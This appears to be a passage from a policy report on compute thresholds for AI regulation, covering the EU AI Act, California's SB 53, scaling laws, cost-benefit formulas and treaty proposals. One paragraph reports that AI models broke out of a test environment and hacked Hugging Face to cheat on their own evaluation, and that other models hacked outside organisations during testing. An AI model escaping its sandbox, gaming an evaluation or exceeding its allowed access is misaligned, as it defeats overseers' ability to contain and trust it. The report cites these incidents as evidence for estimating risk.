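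After a designation, the burden moves to the provider. It can ask the Commission to reassess the model after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52 doesn't give a provider that failed to rebut the presumption the right to request reassessment. However, the Commission says it may set conditions for a later reassessment when it decides on that provider's arguments.

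Designation takes staff and expertise, and the panel is new. The European Commission's 30 July announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions that the panel had recently met for the first time. By then, the duties for models in the class had applied for almost a year. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

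### Decisions so far

The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. In October 2026, its online copy of Article 52 did not link to such a list. The July announcement did not name any designated models or successful rebuttals. An unofficial website had reported designations in May 2026, but the announcement does not confirm them.

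This doesn't show that the Commission has made no decisions. Models above 10^25 enter the class without a designation, so the Commission may have had little need to designate any. Article 52 also doesn't require it to publish its answers to providers' arguments, so a successful rebuttal might be visible only as a name missing from the list. The Commission has been guarded about related facts too. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

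The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, seems to have a working idea of which providers are covered. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Standards normally become clearer as officials and courts decide cases and others read the results. Without published decisions, a provider just above 10^25 knows it has the burden of proof but can't tell how far behind the leading models its own must be for a rebuttal to succeed.

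### Critics who want a different number

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the corporate firm Cravath, accept the case for bright lines. They argue that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. They object to compute because it is an indirect measure of what a model can do. They mention several other ways to sort models, but each would have its own problems as a bright line.

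| Measure | When a developer knows it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | After at least part of the training | Depend on the choice of test and how testers run it |
| Revenue | Before training | Describes the company, not the model |
| Number of users | After release | Misses a dangerous model with few users |
| Uses | Often only after release | Customers find new uses, and someone must judge which ones count |
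| Number of parameters | Before training | Leaves out the amount and quality of training data |

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also warn that compute thresholds could steer developers towards designs that need fewer operations, even when those designs are no safer. A developer might stop training just below the threshold and release a model with more errors and biases than it would otherwise have. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give no example of a company doing this. In the EU, the Commission could designate such a model anyway, which makes stopping short less attractive.

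Other fixed thresholds would create similar incentives. A developer could hold down its score on a benchmark that triggered duties, or limit registrations to stay below a user threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn don't choose a replacement for compute. The European Commission (2025) has explored some alternatives. That October, it published a series of six outside studies, including one on measuring a model's reach and another on identifying high-impact capabilities directly. A capability measure would be closer to the Act's actual test, but a developer could not apply it with certainty before training, when the Act first requires notice.

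## What training compute measures and what gets counted

A developer can count training operations before it has a model to test, but the count is only indirect evidence of danger. It is informative if more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error makes the model more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The evidence that more compute lowers prediction error is strong. The link between error and capability has weakened since reasoning models arrived in 2024, and nobody has done a good job of measuring the link between capability and harm.

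### From compute to prediction error

Developers measure prediction error as loss. If a model assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.8 gives 0.22. The model's overall loss is the average over a body of text it has not seen. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

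Loss falls with compute in a regular way. Researchers often write the relationship, known as a scaling law, like this:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

In the formula L = E + A·C^(−α), L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable, and researchers fit A and α to data. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which reduces it by about 11 percent. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs were clearly associated with lower loss.

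But a developer with better data or a better model design can get the same result from fewer operations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by training small models on different combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the improvement in data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in design to a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed for the same result in 2019. The models were trained with only a millionth of the compute in the EU's threshold and scored on fairly easy tests, so the exact figures may not hold for frontier models.

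Erben and colleagues accept that training gets more efficient, but reply that companies have tended to use the savings to train larger models. If that continues, the most capable models would still be among the largest. A December 2026 statement from Anthropic makes this less certain. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in a single training run, often far fewer.

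### From prediction error to capability

Compute predicts a model's average score across many tests better than its score on any one test. Erben and colleagues call even the relationship between compute and average scores weak, and say that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. This makes compute less useful to regulators, who worry about particular abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen.

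Post-training weakens the link further. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, get a lot of this training and learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

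Reasoning training has a large effect on capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5, a larger model without the same reasoning training, had a lower loss than either but scored 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's figures. Ranking these models by their pre-training would therefore put GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored higher.

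Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an industry-wide acceleration in capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models, when developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation to produce each answer. One index, built from a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The change may have reached companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread with entries from as late as 2026, finds that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic only in late 2025. Its pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, two companies could have used similar amounts of compute in early 2025 and produced quite different models.

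The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and reported results close to o1's in mathematics and programming. By DeepSeek's own figures, the base model had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 percent of R1's compute went into post-training, which brings the total to roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the EU's threshold, yet R1 competed with one of the best models in the world.

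### OpenAI's loss data

That same month, Caputo (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025) warned that laws on frontier AI largely assumed progress would come from scaling up pre-training, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 on the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5 supported much of this. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

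Pre-training then sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's tests of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

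METR estimates the jump at between four and ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that the sample of code was small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the results may not correct for a change in how the company splits text into tokens. Before 2026, capability rose while loss barely moved. Loss then fell much faster in 2026, but two capability indexes show no matching jump. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which pre-training loss does not measure.

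The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then caught up in 2026 by applying the research and compute it had accumulated. An operation count would have registered any gains from using more compute but missed much of the gains from better methods. METR's chart plots loss against release date, not compute, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

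Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Loss would reflect gains from better data and design that an operation count misses. But it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, and each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can't directly compare the numbers. A company could also manipulate its loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. They still favour such limits as one part of a wider agreement, with a third party to judge compliance.

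### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models can do more harm, partly because many abilities are useful to attackers as well as defenders. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures have larger effects. These reasons establish that harm tends to increase with capability, but not by how much. Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, say that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood".

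In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against using compute to measure risk because the relationship between the two was uncertain and changing quickly. Small models were beating much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers could improve performance with better data or more computation at the time of use. Researchers also had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. A fixed threshold could therefore become obsolete soon after lawmakers adopted it.

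When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, applying strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions whether or not the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

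Heim and Koessler write that Hooker's critique raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and misrepresents existing laws. They defend compute as a first filter, mainly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training, and a cloud company can check the figure from the chips it rented out, without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so the duties fall on developers with money. Developers can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because a model trained with the same methods and less compute is usually weaker.

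Events since 2024 have supported Hooker's factual claims more than they have weakened the defence of compute as a first filter. R1 and o3 show that the amount of pre-training has become a poorer guide to capability, but developers can still estimate compute early and outsiders can still check it. It is also acceptable for a first filter to flag some harmless models, because closer tests follow. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because the law may never require those tests. Hooker and Newsom both worried about such models.

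Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was partly factual, since tests could show whether a small model is as dangerous as a large one. It also involved a value judgment about how much extra work a law should impose on developers of large models with harmless uses. A year after vetoing the bill, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes lighter duties. This suggests that the threshold alone would not have led him to veto SB 1047.

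### Which operations count

The EU's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, describes this as computation for activities that take place before deployment and are "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". Its examples include generating synthetic data (training text written by a model) as well as pre-training and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data.

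These differences can decide whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 60 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, then uses a fifth as much compute for post-training. A larger model, with 200 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, generated 5 trillion tokens for the project. The developer included the best 2 trillion in the 20 trillion and discarded the rest. Generating a token requires only the forward pass, so it takes 2 operations per active parameter, compared with 6 for training on a token. The developer also abandoned an earlier pre-training run after 1.5 × 10^24 operations.

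| Computation added to the count | Operations | Running total | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | Below |
| Post-training | One fifth of 7.2 × 10^24 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 | Below |
| Writing the synthetic text used in training | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 0.8 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | Below |
| Writing the synthetic text thrown away | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | Above |
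| The abandoned run | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.21 × 10^25 | Above |
| Training the larger model | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 | Above |

The developer and the regulator could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about where to stop adding.

Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the compute count. They argue that scaling laws describe only pre-training, and that developers and other firms that adapt the model fine-tune it too often to keep recalculating the total. They also wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. R1's post-training, at 20 percent, has weakened that last argument. If the law ignored post-training, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

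But the count is still an inaccurate measure of capability when it includes post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, yet in the example it adds only a fifth to the total. If "a single training run" in McCandlish's statement about Claude means pre-training alone, some of the models it covers could still exceed 10^26 under California's rule.

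Developers can make a reasonable case for excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data. Nobody counts the effort people put into writing the rest of the training text, and a model learns the same things from a document whoever wrote it. If one company generates a dataset and another buys an identical copy, the resulting models could be equally capable but have different compute totals. The buyer may not know how much compute the seller used. A company that trains ten models on the same dataset might also have to count the same generation compute ten times, once for each model.

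The case for counting the compute used to generate training data is strongest when a model generates its own. In self-play, for instance, a program improves by playing against itself, and producing the games can take much of the computation. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar because the model has to write many attempts before a grader can score them. If a rule excluded all compute used to generate text, a developer could leave out much of the computation that made the model capable.

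Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation "directly contributing to parameter updates" in the deployed model by default, with specific exclusions under clear criteria, so a developer would need a reason to leave something out. They admit that any definition creates an incentive to design models around it, and that the definition of "cumulative compute" may need frequent reassessment. Heim and Koessler's rule of counting only pre-training is easier to apply, and it would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, an exclusion developers might prefer.

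In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, often from the larger model's answers. The law could count only the smaller model's training, or add the computation used to generate the answers. It could also add the larger model's training, which would put the example at 4.8 × 10^25. Including that training accounts for all the earlier work the smaller model benefits from. But if the larger model is already above the threshold, every model distilled from it would be too, even a tiny one that can do little more than summarise emails.

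**Discarded work.** Erben and colleagues' definition would exclude the abandoned run because it contributed no parameters to the finished model. The EU's phrase about activities intended to enhance capabilities could be read more broadly, since the developer may have learned from the failure. But counting every failed experiment would measure the company's research budget more than the model, and would penalise developers who try more things before settling on a design. The discarded synthetic text is harder to classify because the model never trained on it, but the developer had to generate it to select the better text.

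**Computation at use.** A reasoning model often gives better answers if it can write more intermediate steps. The EU's wording excludes this computation because it takes place after deployment. Adding it to the training total would not work well anyway. If the example model writes 100,000 tokens to answer a hard question, it uses about 1.2 × 10^16 operations, roughly a billionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. About 830 million such answers would together reach the threshold, but the later answers would be no more dangerous than the earlier ones. To find out what longer reasoning adds, evaluators have to test the model with different limits on answer length.

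### Measurement and coverage

Better measurement can settle part of the dispute over what compute to count. A developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with synthetic data and one without, and compare their capabilities, or compare a distilled model with one trained from scratch. These experiments would show which operations improve a model and by how much, but Erben and colleagues warn that gathering such evidence on efficiency can be prohibitively expensive.

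Regulators could accept the same experimental results and still disagree about which developers should have legal duties. Suppose the experiments showed that the synthetic data in the example improved the model slightly. A regulator who worried most about missing a dangerous model would include the discarded text, which would put the model above the threshold, while one who worried more about burdening a harmless model could exclude it.

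The effect of a counting rule also depends on the threshold it is paired with. Erben and colleagues would use compute to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 alongside their inclusive rule. The example model would be below that threshold in every row of the table, even with the larger model's training included.

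## Where to draw the line: missed dangers against needless burdens

A lower compute threshold brings more of the dangerous models under the law, but also more of the harmless ones. Leaving out a dangerous model is a miss, and treating a harmless one as dangerous is a false alarm. Compute predicts danger too poorly for any threshold to avoid both mistakes, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss.

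### When oversight is worth its cost

One way to decide is to compare the harm that oversight would prevent, on average, with what it would cost. Covering a model pays if:

p × r × H > C

In this formula, p is the chance that the model is dangerous, H is the harm a dangerous model would do without oversight, r is the share of that harm that oversight would prevent, and C is the cost of overseeing one model.

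In a hypothetical example, a threshold covers 20 models, each with a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Oversight would avert half the harm and costs €10 million per model.

Total cost: 20 × €10 million = €200 million

Average harm averted: 20 × 0.01 × 0.5 × H = 0.1 × H

Break-even: H = €200 million ÷ 0.1 = €2 billion

Covering the 20 models is worth the cost if a dangerous model would do more than €2 billion of harm. Now suppose a lower threshold would add 80 smaller models, each with only a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous.

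| | 20 largest models | Next 80 models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each is dangerous | 1% | 0.1% |
| Total cost of oversight | €200 million | €800 million |
| Harm at which oversight breaks even | €2 billion | €20 billion |
| Average harm averted if H is €10 billion | €1 billion | €400 million |

If H is €10 billion, the higher threshold, which covers only the 20 largest models, is better than the lower one, which covers all 100. Overseeing the 20 largest costs €200 million and averts €1 billion of harm, while overseeing the other 80 costs €800 million and averts only €400 million. Covering all 100 would still avert more harm than it costs, €1.4 billion against €1 billion, so a regulator needs to check whether the additional models are worth covering as well as whether the whole group is.

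### Estimates and judgments in the formula

The chance p that a model is dangerous is a matter of fact, once people agree on what counts as dangerous, but nobody has a good estimate of it. If p for the 20 largest models could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 percent, the break-even harm could be anywhere from €200 billion down to €200 million.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation, as Stan reported. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). These incidents make it hard to argue that p is close to zero for the most advanced models, but they are much less useful for estimating the danger from a model with a tenth of the compute.

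The share of harm that oversight averts, r, is also a factual question, and it depends on what the law requires and when. According to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises, it was unclear whether European regulators could act on the Hugging Face breach, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. For harm of that kind, r could be low even for a model well above the threshold.

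Putting a figure on H takes a value judgment as well as a forecast, so people who agree about what the technology will do can still set different thresholds. Suppose everyone agrees that a dangerous model would kill 1,000 people and destroy €1 billion of property. Someone who values each life at €500,000 puts H at €1.5 billion, which is too low to justify covering any of the models in the example. At €10 million a life, H is €11 billion, and the 20 largest models are worth covering. At €20 million a life, H is €21 billion, and all 100 are worth covering.

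Laws rarely state such a price. California's definition of a catastrophic risk has two alternative thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Treating the two as equivalent implies about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured, but the legislature did not present them as an exchange rate.

C includes staff time and testing, which accountants can estimate fairly well, but it also includes lost benefits. If the duties delay a model that would have helped doctors diagnose a disease, some patients are worse off, so there may be lives on both sides of the comparison. The formula also doesn't account for who bears C, which may matter too.

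The formula also treats a one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths as equal to ten certain deaths. Some people would accept that. Others would pay more to prevent the large disaster, because a society may not recover from it, and no measurement could prove either group wrong.

Finally, the formula omits what regulators learn. Heim and Koessler list two main purposes of a compute threshold, which are to give visibility into the risks and to make companies invest in understanding them. Covering a few harmless models has some value if the results improve everyone's estimate of p. That benefit shrinks as similar models keep producing the same result.

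### Above, at or below the frontier

Nobody can confidently estimate the formula's inputs, so regulators have mostly set their thresholds relative to the largest existing models. Heim and Koessler describe three positions for a threshold, with ranges based on the frontier models of 2024.

| Position | Range in 2024 | Main reason for it | Mistake it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | New models may have abilities nobody predicted | Misses any danger in existing models |
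| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | The best existing models may already show warning signs | Some misses below the line and some false alarms above it |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | Nobody knows the full abilities of existing models | The most false alarms |

A threshold above the frontier limits regulation to the few models most likely to cause surprises. It suits a regulator who believes existing models are safe, and President Biden's executive order took this position. If that belief is wrong, the law misses every dangerous model already in use.

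The EU set its threshold at the frontier. By 2024 some companies had reported that their leading models lacked dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler suggest that governments may want to check such claims and make sure that every company at the frontier tests for these abilities. Someone who doesn't believe the models are dangerous can still accept this argument if they think the companies' word is not enough.

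Heim and Koessler call a threshold below the frontier "a very cautious approach". It provides a large margin of safety, but companies have to assess many models that turn out to be harmless, and regulators have to check the reports. Philipp Hacker proposed such a threshold, 10^24 FLOP, in December 2023. Heim and Koessler think one could become justified if society adapts too slowly to more capable models.

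They also suggest that a regulator could add a buffer of about a factor of ten, because developers may find better ways to improve a model after its main training run. A regulator who thinks danger begins at 10^26 would then set the threshold at 10^25. Better forecasts of those improvements could narrow the buffer, but its size would still depend on how much the regulator wants to avoid missing a dangerous model.

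The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one but carries heavier duties. Heavier duties raise C, which is a reason to cover fewer models. But they should also raise r, since a company that has to reduce risks will probably prevent more harm than one that only has to report them. Combining a lower threshold with heavier duties makes sense if the additional harm averted is worth the additional cost, but the negotiators published no calculation comparing the two.

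These positions also shift as models grow. A few models had passed 10^26 by 2026, so the EU's unchanged threshold of 10^25 is now below the frontier by Heim and Koessler's definition.

### The 10 to 20 most advanced models

Erben and colleagues base the threshold on how many models a regulator should examine. They would cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they propose raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the lower threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

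The argument makes one claim about risk, which tests of the older models could confirm or refute, and another about workload, which depends on how many models a regulator can examine properly. Erben and colleagues treat that capacity as a firm limit. They expected the number of models above 10^25 to grow quickly, perhaps into the hundreds, and warned that the authorities could run short of staff to assess them.

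In setting a threshold, Erben and colleagues weigh which models and risks the law should capture, what resources the regulator has, and what the duties cost developers. A low threshold could hold back innovation and make it harder for research institutions and small developers to enter the market, while a high one could leave potentially transformative systems without effective oversight. Erben and colleagues do not offer a formula for trading these off. They write that questions such as which models to capture are "difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective", because the answer also depends on the goals of the law and on practical limits.

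A law that aims to cover 10 to 20 models may cover too few or too many. If 40 models are dangerous, it misses at least half of them, and if none are, it needlessly burdens every company it covers. Ranking models by compute shows which are largest, but not how many are dangerous.

There are still good reasons to start from a ranking. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Experts also understand the newest models least, so regulators are likely to learn the most from examining them. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission can still designate it. Erben and colleagues rely on this when they say that classification by threshold need not be perfect, but the safeguard works only if someone at the Commission has time to examine models below the threshold.

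### When staffing sets the line

Stan's figure of 36 staff for the EU's evaluation unit is close to an official one. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

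Suppose a thorough evaluation takes three people a full year. A unit of 36 could then evaluate 12 models a year. ABC News reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people. If all of them became evaluators, the unit could evaluate 24 a year. A regulator who set the threshold by how many models the unit could evaluate would then lower it to cover twice as many, even though no model had become more dangerous.

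Limited staff is still a legitimate reason to cover fewer models, because a regulator may do more good by examining a few well. A safety report averts less harm if nobody reads it. Spreading 36 people over 100 models could make every check superficial and lower r for the models that matter most.

But the size of the staff is also a choice. If each new evaluator cost €150,000 a year (another invented figure), 38 of them would cost €5.7 million, less than the cost of overseeing a single model in the earlier example. A legislature worried about misses could pay for them instead of raising the threshold. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Transformer also put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the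 £100 million its British counterpart started with.

Money may not solve the problem quickly, because evaluators with the right skills are scarce. Transformer found that at least two people had left the EU office for the British institute within a year. In the short run the Commission has to work with the people it has, so a temporary limit based on staffing is easier to defend than a permanent one.

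The law can also cover more models than officials examine. Under the AI Act, providers have to evaluate their own models, so the Act could apply to 50 models while the AI Office inspected 12. The difficulty is that this relies on trusting providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

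In the formula, unchecked duties have a lower r, though probably not zero. If they avert 10 percent of the harm instead of 50, the break-even harm for the 20 largest models rises from €2 billion to €10 billion. Covering models that nobody has time to inspect might still be worthwhile, but only if the possible harm is larger.

### Proposed treaty limits

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would prohibit training above some amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that named such a limit. The lowest is in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI is an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction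 if anyone builds it with current methods. The next lowest is the "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which would block training runs beyond a critical size. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre both proposed 10^27 FLOP.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, includes one by Bilge that would reserve mid-sized training runs for a joint international laboratory.

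| Proposal | Prohibited above | Restricted above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22, with approval and monitoring |
| Compute Pause Button | 10^25 | No figure |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^23, joint laboratory only |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25, with a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25, with a licence |

The prohibitions differ by a factor of 1,000, but the number alone doesn't show how strict a proposal is. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would need a licence from Miotti and Aguirre's regulators, while the other three proposals would stop the run. Under the AI Act, the same developer would have to notify the Commission and manage the risks. Miotti's own proposals fall at both ends of the range, since an earlier one with Akash Wasil would have reserved all training above 10^24 operations for a multinational consortium.

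If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the AI Act makes its developer pay for some unnecessary assessments, whereas a ban would keep everyone from having the model. MIRI's limit would prohibit new models on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, although people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial abilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

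They accept these burdens because the harm they fear is human extinction. They cite surveys in which many experts put the chance of this at around 10 percent. With a world population of 8 billion, that amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Even a one in 10,000 chance would amount to 800,000. Anyone who accepts these figures and believes the ban would work will find a very large C acceptable.

In a post explaining the limit, MIRI says it aims to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. A limit that is too low would therefore lose a great deal of value. But nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent system would need, and MIRI describes even 10^24 as a gamble. MIRI did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but it still set the limit below the frontier, partly to allow for delay in bringing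 a treaty into force. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a treaty took two years to come into force, a run of 10^24 would by then produce what 9 × 10^24 produces today.

MIRI also explains that a different aim would justify a different limit. Someone who mainly feared job losses might want to prevent any improvement on existing models, since even small gains could put people out of work. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes is some way beyond the current frontier. Two negotiators with identical forecasts could therefore want different limits.

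A limit that nobody can enforce has a low r, even when extinction makes H so large that the formula can seem to justify almost any limit. One commenter on MIRI's post thought that superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 operations, about 27 hours on a single H100 chip, but did not want a limit that low because enforcing it would be impractical. MIRI acknowledges that higher limits are easier to monitor, since a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips, but gives this little weight.

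### Two readings of the same uncertainty

MIRI compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is, and who should therefore brake hard. By this analogy, not knowing how much compute is dangerous is a reason to set a low threshold, because driving over the cliff is so much worse than stopping too early.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, make a more moderate precautionary argument. For severe risks in general, they recommend safety margins wide enough to allow for errors in the estimates. They point out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to produce a very broad range. Regulators who wait for precise figures may not act until after the harm, so Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

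Someone who gives more weight to innovation can argue from the same broad range. If p might be 10 percent or 0.01 percent, the case for burdening a particular model is unproven, while the cost of compliance is certain. The benefits of a model that nobody trains are also easy to overlook, because patients don't know which treatments it would have led to. On this view the fog analogy is a poor fit, because the driver knows that the cliff exists and loses only a little time by stopping, whereas people disagree about whether AI at a given scale is dangerous at all, and stopping could mean losing a great deal.

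Advocates of precaution reply that needless burdens are easier to correct than missed dangers. A regulator can lift a duty that turns out to be unnecessary, and Heim and Koessler make this a condition of basing precautionary safeguards on compute, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Some losses from over-regulation are permanent too, including the deaths of patients who needed a delayed treatment and the closure of companies that couldn't afford to comply. Which losses are larger is partly a question of fact, but how to act before anyone knows is a value judgment on which both sides can be reasonable.

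They may find it easier to agree on light duties than on heavy ones. Suppose a simple notice to the regulator costs €100,000 and prevents 5 percent of the harm. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous, the notice breaks even when the potential harm is €2 billion, compared with €20 billion for the full oversight in the earlier example. A legislature could require notice at 10^24 and full assessment only at 10^26, and people whose estimates of p differed by a factor of ten might both vote for it.

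## Who carries the cost of a threshold

Comparing total costs with total harm doesn't show who bears them. Large developers pay for staff, tests and delays. New entrants may have to pay nearly as much from far smaller budgets. Developers who give their models away may have no sales to cover the expense, and firms that adapt someone else's model can take on duties of their own. Taxpayers fund the regulator, and the public bears the risk from models the law leaves out. Lawmakers can shift these burdens among the groups by moving a threshold or adding a condition to it. People can disagree about who should bear each burden even when they agree on its size.

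### Duties and penalties

Some EU duties begin well below 10^25 operations, and California places lighter duties on developers with less revenue. The table draws on the European Commission's *General FAQ* and the text of California's SB 53.

| Developer | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model below 10^25 | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
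| EU, above 10^25 | All of these, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | The same |
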